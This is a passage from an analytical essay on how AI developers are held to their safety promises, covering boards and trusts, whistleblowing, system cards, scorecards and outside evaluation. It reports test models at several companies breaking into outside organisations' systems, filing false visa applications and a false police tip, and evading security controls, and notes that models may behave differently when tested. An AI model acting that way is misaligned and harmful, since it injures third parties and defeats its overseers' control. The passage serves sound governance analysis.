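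OpenAI called off a launch it had prepared and confirmed a flaw that no outsider could have discovered. This is good evidence that safety tests inside a company can stop a product. A company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to volunteer that its newest model had failed on safety.

Outsiders could confirm little beyond the cancellation, because they could not see the test results, the standard that the model missed or how far it fell short. They also could not tell how much commercial considerations influenced the decision. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models a week before the cancellation, so it had new products to sell. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter. The decision may have cost OpenAI only about a month of sales from a better model.

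It's also uncertain whether the Preparedness Framework played any part in stopping the release. The 2025 version sets thresholds that trigger compulsory safeguards for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not for a tendency to deceive researchers or exceed instructions. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, referred to the company's standards for alignment tests. If those standards stopped the release, the most effective rule was one that outsiders could not read, and OpenAI could weaken it before the next launch without them noticing.

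## Boards, trusts and employees as internal checks

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the managers who decide whether a model is safe enough to release are also responsible for its sales. A company can limit itself by giving some of that power to people with no money at stake. In the condition G < p × L, G is zero for a trustee who owns no shares, because the trustee gains nothing from a breach that profits the company. But the trustee may depend on managers for information, or hesitate to damage a company that employs thousands of people.

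### A charter that permits restraint

The mildest internal check is the company's legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The directors of an ordinary company have less freedom. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that its directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought him the wrong owner.

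A public benefit charter allows directors to refuse such an offer, but rarely forces them to. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit, so a member of the public who is harmed can't use the charter against them. A company can also give up the status, as Musk's xAI did in 2024. Few people noticed until CNBC reported the change the following year.

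### The board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI's original structure went much further by giving a non-profit's board control of the commercial business. The board's duty was to the mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The board had the legal power to remove Altman, and no court overturned its decision. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many had a financial reason to want the company intact, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

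The threat worked because the staff could take their skills elsewhere. If they had moved to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with few employees, and the work would have continued at Microsoft, which had no comparable duty to the mission. A board's power to dismiss managers is a weak check when the managers and staff can leave together and rebuild the business.

The episode is weaker evidence about how a board would fare if it tried to stop a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. The directors gave almost no details in public, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they couldn't assess. They might have reacted differently to test results showing that a product could help people make weapons.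 Delaying one release would also have threatened their jobs and shares much less than removing Altman did.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit, which was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions for not opposing the change. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

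The terms also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of public benefit corporation directors, who may weigh profit against safety. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance. The company can rewrite its Preparedness Framework on its own, but the attorneys general can object if it breaks these commitments to them.

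The committee can still only intervene. Normally, an internal group assesses a model, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The committee therefore has to learn of a problem in time and then overrule a decision the chief executive has already settled. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well such a company is governed because it is required to publish so little.

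The foundation also has money at stake, because it owns 26 per cent of the company, a holding worth about $130 billion when the restructuring took effect. A decision that lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth would then have cost the foundation about $13 billion it could have spent on charity. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Aprill thinks the settlement is much better than earlier plans that would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants, but she doubts that people who sit on both boards can ignore the potential profits.

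Delaware's terms partly address this overlap by giving the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. Two such directors can raise concerns but can't outvote the rest of the foundation's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, already met the condition. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the foundation in September 2026, a month before the deadline, and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

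Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its departure from its non-profit origins, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026. The arrangement agreed in 2025 was still in place when Stokel-Walker described it in November 2026.

### Who sits on Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created a trust that can elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the reason: AI could do enormous harm to people who never deal with its developer, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The trust has the same purpose as the company and holds a special class of stock, Class T, which gives it power over board seats but pays nothing. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, explained that it would begin by choosing one of five directors and later choose three.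 It now chooses four of seven.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms, in consultation with the company. Of the original five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah remains. He heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three others as of late October: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who had joined in January, was no longer a trustee.

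These trustees are distinguished, but none made their name in AI safety. Christiano was a founding trustee and now sits on the OpenAI foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, called the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character and told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could raise questions about independence. Stubbs, the newest trustee, advised Harvard's largest faculty on AI until October and in that role helped secure access to several leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

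### What the trust can do

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. But Anthropic's prospectus says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. The trust can act only through its directors. To stop a release that the chief executive wants, it would have to persuade them to overrule or dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would. That might work over months, but probably not in the few days before a launch. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such a decision to go to the board.

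Even the trust's majority on the board has been fragile. Directors it had chosen became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty five months later, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties, so the trust's directors could not outvote him even if they all agreed. The trust could have regained its majority at any time by filling the seat.

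Two of its appointees, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL. Anthropic has also used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on the nominations and governance committee.

### Who can undo the trust

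Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included ways to change it. In 2023 the company said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. It did not state the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited this as a reason to suspect that investors could overrule the trust whenever it mattered.

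The company's charter does not let shareholders convert the trust's stock without the trust's consent, so loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement. In early October, neither that agreement nor a voting agreement that might bind the trust in its choice of directors was public, so outsiders could not check how firmly Anthropic had bound itself.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed the balance again. A company owned by the seven founders now holds a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The share carries no right to profits, and new stock can't dilute it. It lapses if the company that owns it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Lichtenberg reports that the share follows the public's vote if a majority of the founders can't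 agree on how to vote.

The listing therefore protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks, but it does less to protect the public from the founders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, through a further class of shares that gives employees a vote on a few matters. OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. On Mowshowitz's reading, a similar alliance at Anthropic could do so by voting. The founders would still need the employees' agreement, which is a safeguard if staff care more about safety than their managers do.

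Some critics object that mission guardians can be too strong or too clumsy. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard paper that calls this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept selling there, so the directors lost control of the sales they wanted to stop. The Harvard paper treats OpenAI as another case, and the events of 2023 fit. The board tried to restrain its chief executive, and he emerged with most of his opponents gone.

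### Companies with ordinary boards

Google and Meta have no trust or foundation above their boards. In 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 per cent at Meta. These votes let them choose the directors, who have no special duty to put safety ahead of shareholders. Founder control can shield a company from impatient investors, as it does at Anthropic, but if Zuckerberg himself is impatient, nobody at Meta can outvote him. The White House Accord calls for its signatories to have an independent board committee, which would add a check that these companies' founders did not design.

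DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a separate legal structure so that Google's management would not have sole control of very powerful AI. Google turned them down, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. In 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of its members.

### Employees as monitors

Employees can see what trustees and regulators usually can't, such as unpublished test results, skipped procedures and models that the company has not released. Suppose n people know of a breach and each has an independent chance q of telling outsiders. The probability that at least one does so is

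p = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose twenty people know that a developer skipped the month of safety testing it had promised. If each has a 1 per cent chance of speaking out, the chance that the breach is exposed is about 18 per cent. If protection from retaliation raises each person's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of exposure rises to about 64 per cent. With $100 million to gain and $400 million to lose, as in the earlier example, the breach stops paying once the chance of exposure passes 25 per cent. Better protection would therefore deter it, even though each employee would still have a 95 per cent chance of staying silent.

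Assuming independence is optimistic, because the same contract or fear can silence all twenty people. Employees who own shares also lose money if a scandal lowers the price. And many of them may approve of what the company is doing.

Most employees would start with an internal channel. It needs a recipient who is not the subject of the complaint, a way to stay anonymous and a ban on retaliation. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and that complaints about the officer would go to board members. The second provision matters because the officer helps decide on releases. Anonymity is harder to guarantee, because if only five people saw a test result, a manager can often guess who complained.

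An internal reporting channel can also work as intended without changing the company's decision. The safety staff who warned about Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Amodei himself, and Anthropic still released the model without the stricter safeguards. The company may have been right about that model, but an internal report puts no pressure on managers who have already heard the objection and rejected it.

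OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that they may go to government agencies. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven leading developers and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that ban retaliation, but did not write them for disputes over dangerous models. Publication lets employees and outsiders compare a policy with other companies' policies and notice if it gets weaker, but it doesn't show how many people use the hotline or what happens to their reports. State law now has to supply some of the protection that a company's policy can't guarantee.

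### The price of speaking after leaving

OpenAI published that policy after a dispute over its treatment of former staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

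The clause meant that the company's critics would lose money if they exposed it, which lowered q for everyone who left. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that contained such provisions. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and within days it released most former employees from the agreements. It changed course because one person refused to sign and a journalist obtained the papers, not because an internal check caught the problem.

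Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. It said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns, and it later wrote that promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy. A month earlier, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter asking all developers to go further. The letter asked them to let people raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against anyone who went public after other routes had failed.

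### The resignations of September 2026

Jacob Coxon had less to expose than Kokotajlo. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined because he wanted a more cautious employer. In early September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). Another researcher, Bilal Chughtai, resigned publicly that month.

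Coxon objected mainly to the race itself, which Anthropic's rules allowed, so a hotline for reporting breaches would have been of little use to him. Support from colleagues who stayed at Anthropic made his warning harder to dismiss. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes this public support from current staff as the main difference from earlier resignations.

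*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, helped by calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next model. Coxon may have contributed to that decision, but by then the company faced so many other pressures that nobody outside it can say how much.

Employees have sometimes forced a specific decision. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and the company chose not to renew it. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. Staff can win a concession when a company needs to keep them, but they then have to check that the company sticks to it. Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon, can still do this from the inside because he stayed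 rather than resigning in protest.

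## Public safety reports, incident disclosures and scorecards

Unlike employees, outsiders depend on what a company publishes, what its staff leak and what its victims notice to judge whether it keeps its promises. Most voluntary promises about AI carry no fine, so bad publicity is often the only penalty for breaking one.

### From disclosure to penalty

Publicity can enforce a promise only if the company discloses what it did and outsiders compare this with what it promised. Customers, staff, investors or officials must then penalize the company if it broke the promise.

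Any of these steps can fail. The company may not know about the breach, or may describe it too vaguely for anyone to recognise. The promise may be so loose that no conduct clearly breaks it. Few people have time to check a report of nearly 200 pages. Customers may notice a breach and keep buying because the product is good and the danger falls mostly on other people.

In the condition G < p × L, the chance p that a company suffers for a breach is therefore the product of the chances of each step that leads to the loss. The developer in the earlier example would gain $100 million by skipping its safety tests and lose $400 million if caught. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that its published reports reveal the omission, a 70 per cent chance that an outsider then notices, and a 50 per cent chance that customers then leave. That makes p 0.245 and the expected loss $98 million, so the developer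 still comes out slightly ahead by skipping the tests, even though each step is at least 50 per cent likely.

### What system cards contain and omit

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The idea comes from a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, who proposed short "model cards" stating what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. Cards for frontier models can now exceed a hundred pages. They typically give scores on standard tests of ability, show how often the model refuses dangerous requests and describe attempts to get past its safeguards. They also report tests of whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and say whether the company thinks the model has crossed a capability threshold.

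Companies tend to leave out the same information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers disclose least about their training data, the computing power they use, and how people use their models. Companies often publish test results but seldom explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies in the study adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may do well on them and badly on similar problems, so without this information readers can't tell how much a good score means.

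A card also mostly describes a model just before its release. It usually contains little about what happened once millions of people had access, and staff may have used the model inside the company for months before the card appeared. The developer chooses which tests to run and which results to print. If it leaves out an alarming result, readers can't tell from the card.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

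By 2025 the leading developers had promised governments that they would report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. Several of them released important models that year without a card:

- OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published its card on 25 February.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. It told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. A short one appeared about three weeks after the launch.
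- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said that it would not publish a separate card, because the model was "not a frontier model".
- xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card on 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

OpenAI had a point about GPT-4.1, because the model was weaker at reasoning than some for which the company had already published cards. Google's explanation is less convincing, because the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model can do the same harm whether or not its developer calls it experimental. Both replies depended on a term that the company defined for itself. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied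 that it was keeping them, and the dispute had no formal consequence.

Companies have since become more punctual. OpenAI published a card on the day it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and xAI and Google did the same for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro that November. Since January 2026, California has also required frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a new model, so a late card can now violate state law as well as a company's own commitment. There is less evidence that the contents have improved. Wan and colleagues recorded a sharp fall in overall transparency in 2025.

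### The incidents of 2026

System cards report on dangers that a developer thought to test for. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had to report incidents they had not planned for, in which models undergoing tests had reached the systems of outside organisations without authorisation.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was the first to go public, announcing on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement with Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible.

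Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that disclosure prompted the company to search its own records. It began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular, the company that had helped run the tests, and the three affected organisations on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. At first it reached only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case the following week, also from tests run by Irregular, and promised a full account after its investigation.

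More cases emerged at Anthropic during the autumn. SecurityWeek reports one from January that the first search had missed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describe two that involved public authorities.

| What Anthropic's test models did | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When the public learned |
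|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the systems of three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Entered another outside system | January 2026 | August | September |
| Sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department | May and August 2026 | Late September | 9 October |
| Sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police | July 2026 | Late September | 9 October |

Once Anthropic knew of an incident, it usually reported it within days or weeks. It took three days to notify the organisations in July, and at least a week to tell the State Department in October. Its public report of 9 October confirmed several incidents without identifying the systems involved, and officials supplied those details. The Philadelphia police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that passed before Anthropic noticed the tip.

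Finding incidents took much longer than reporting them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the January case, which the company found only because it was collecting material for METR's outside review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the size of a later search as 481 million transcripts. The article points out that the reporting duties in Europe's AI Act begin only when a company knows of an incident, and that finding out is expensive. The rule therefore gives a careless company a reason not to look for incidents.

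Companies can also respond quickly to a problem they were slow to detect. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors were using its models without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that the access had been open for several weeks.

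For the same reason, the number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of its safety. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and finds 8 of them, while another has 40 and finds 4. The first looks twice as dangerous, although it had a quarter as many incidents. Anthropic dominates the table above partly because it searched widely and published dates. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both investigating cases on that scale, but that total doesn't show how many were serious.

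OpenAI has also tried to make its reporting more regular. In mid-September it introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. It also asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Researchers then said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites that the company had not disclosed.

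### The task force's demand for prompt notice

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's term for all AI, responded on the day Anthropic published its October report. It said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and work with those affected to prevent a repeat. It told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public. The task force's leaders called the process "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that they did not specify any penalty.

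Six days later the task force held its first formal meeting and assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build the reporting system. Developers are to use it to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The demand therefore still formally rests on the voluntary White House Accord, although few companies would lightly defy officials who also oversee national security and consumer protection.

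The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Hoefer explains that they define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause was an outsider tricking the model. The agencies also ask companies to report near-misses, preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Shared definitions could make companies' reports comparable, which they are not when each company decides for itself what to report.

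Hoefer also identifies a serious difficulty with candid reports. They reveal what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to someone suing the company as it is to other developers. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, says that the task force has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Such protection reduces the legal risk of reporting honestly, but it also weakens the incentive to be careful if it covers the incident as well as the report.

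### Who grades the companies

Few customers will compare system cards themselves, so several groups publish scorecards. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, measures only disclosure. The researchers check each company against 100 indicators, such as whether it names its main sources of training data. They ask each company to submit a report, gather the information themselves if it doesn't, and let companies respond.

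The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM led the latest edition with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14. The average may have fallen partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added new companies, including Chinese ones. But Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and some companies withheld facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

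The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as disclosure. The institute's staff collect public evidence and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then give each company a letter grade in the areas they know. They weigh the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages their grades and does not publish the individual ones.

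| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The companies did worst on existential safety, meaning their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and none got more than a D+. Small changes in grades between editions mean little, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on military use and one on serious incidents.

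The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and two of its indicators reflect this. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. It is fair to criticise the grades for this, but the two indicators would determine only about 3 per cent of the overall grade if reviewers weighted every indicator equally.

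SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the text of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. In SaferAI's ratings of July 2025, Anthropic came first with 35 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. SaferAI has since revised its ratings, most recently in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence when it grades frameworks, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be.

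### A good report is not a safe model

A company can be open about its safety practices even if they are poor, or secretive even if they are good. DeepSeek was in the same middle group as Anthropic for transparency in 2025, but it failed the Safety Index while Anthropic came top. IBM's transparency score of 95 is good evidence that it explains its models unusually well, but much weaker evidence about whether they are dangerous. A high rating from SaferAI shows that a company has written a good policy, but not that the company follows it.

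Even the Safety Index, which tries to grade conduct, depends on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. By then, Anthropic's test models had entered outside systems in January and April and had sent the State Department a visa application. Neither the reviewers nor Anthropic knew about these incidents when the reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade.

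### Whether bad publicity changes conduct

The Future of Life Institute says it publishes grades to put companies under reputational pressure. The best evidence that this can work comes from the transparency index. Between 2023 and 2024, every company in both editions published something new, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. The Safety Index had a smaller success in late 2025, when five companies answered its survey for the first time (Cumming 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

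But average transparency fell most of the way back to its 2023 level within about a year and a half. xAI stopped answering the institute's survey in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause, even though they knew reviewers would mark them down for it. Meta's grade rose after it published a fuller framework, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe may explain why it published the framework better than its earlier D does.

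Wan and colleagues found that all five Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) members in their study scored in the middle. They suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, scorecards can push the worst performers to improve but give the others little reason to.

The incidents of 2026 produced a stronger reaction, though mainly from officials and the companies. In August Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a letter from members of Congress that asked Anthropic to release its logs and a full timeline. In a follow-up letter, they noted that OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found signs of a problem. Despite the disclosures, Anthropic had filed for a stock market flotation by late October, less than three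 weeks after it reported the visa applications.

Customers could do little to punish the developers. Three leading developers disclosed the same kind of failure within about two weeks, and none of the nine companies in the Safety Index had earned better than a C+, so a buyer who wanted a frontier model from a company with a clean record had no obvious choice. The Philadelphia police, who received the false tip, also could not punish Anthropic by taking their business elsewhere. Reputation may work better where buyers are large and ask detailed questions. The three most transparent companies in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses.

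## Outside evaluators, audits, certificates and insurance

Scorecards depend on what companies choose to reveal, so outsiders need access to the companies to learn more. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023, and by late 2026 some evaluators had desks in developers' offices. Companies tend to call them all evaluators or auditors, but they do four different jobs: testing models, reviewing a company's argument that its models are safe, auditing whether it keeps its promises, and certifying how it manages risk.

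The labels matter because companies use them in their pledges. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord pledged to work with outside "auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could meet the pledge by hiring a group that tests one model and never checks whether the company follows its own rules. The White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for meeting the pledge.

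### What each check can prove

Outside evaluators test a model and report what it can do and how it behaves. They need access to the model, ideally including early versions and a copy without safeguards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early versions as well as launch candidates. METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

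Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks and the tester runs 5,000, the tester has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, describes three more limits in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). First, a model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Apollo points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose early in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. Third, models may notice that they are being tested and behave differently.

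Reviewers of a safety argument begin with the company's own report. METR, for example, reviewed a 2025 report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. It received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, interviewed key employees, and then gave an opinion on whether the evidence supported the report's conclusion.

Such opinions can be quite specific. METR criticised, among other things, a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research that asked how people used the model. It objected to the size of the sample, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also knew from its own research that people answer such surveys inaccurately. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19 per cent. METR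 added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. These criticisms did not show that the danger was high, since a conclusion can be true even if the evidence given for it is inadequate. A company's conclusion can also seem well supported but be false if the company left something out of the evidence it provided.

An audit needs a rule definite enough to check and records of what the company did. The auditor reports whether the two match, as in the yearly check of procedures that Anthropic's policy requires. Audits can catch skipped tests and missing safeguards, but they don't assess whether the rule itself is strict enough. An auditor could confirm that xAI's models meet the company's own lax target for honesty, but that would not show that the models are honest enough.

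Certificates usually cover a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company handles risk. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023. A company seeking certification decides which parts of its business to include. It must then adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and audit itself. The standard also lists 38 controls, and the company must justify any it leaves out. An accredited certification firm first checks the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a lighter check each year.

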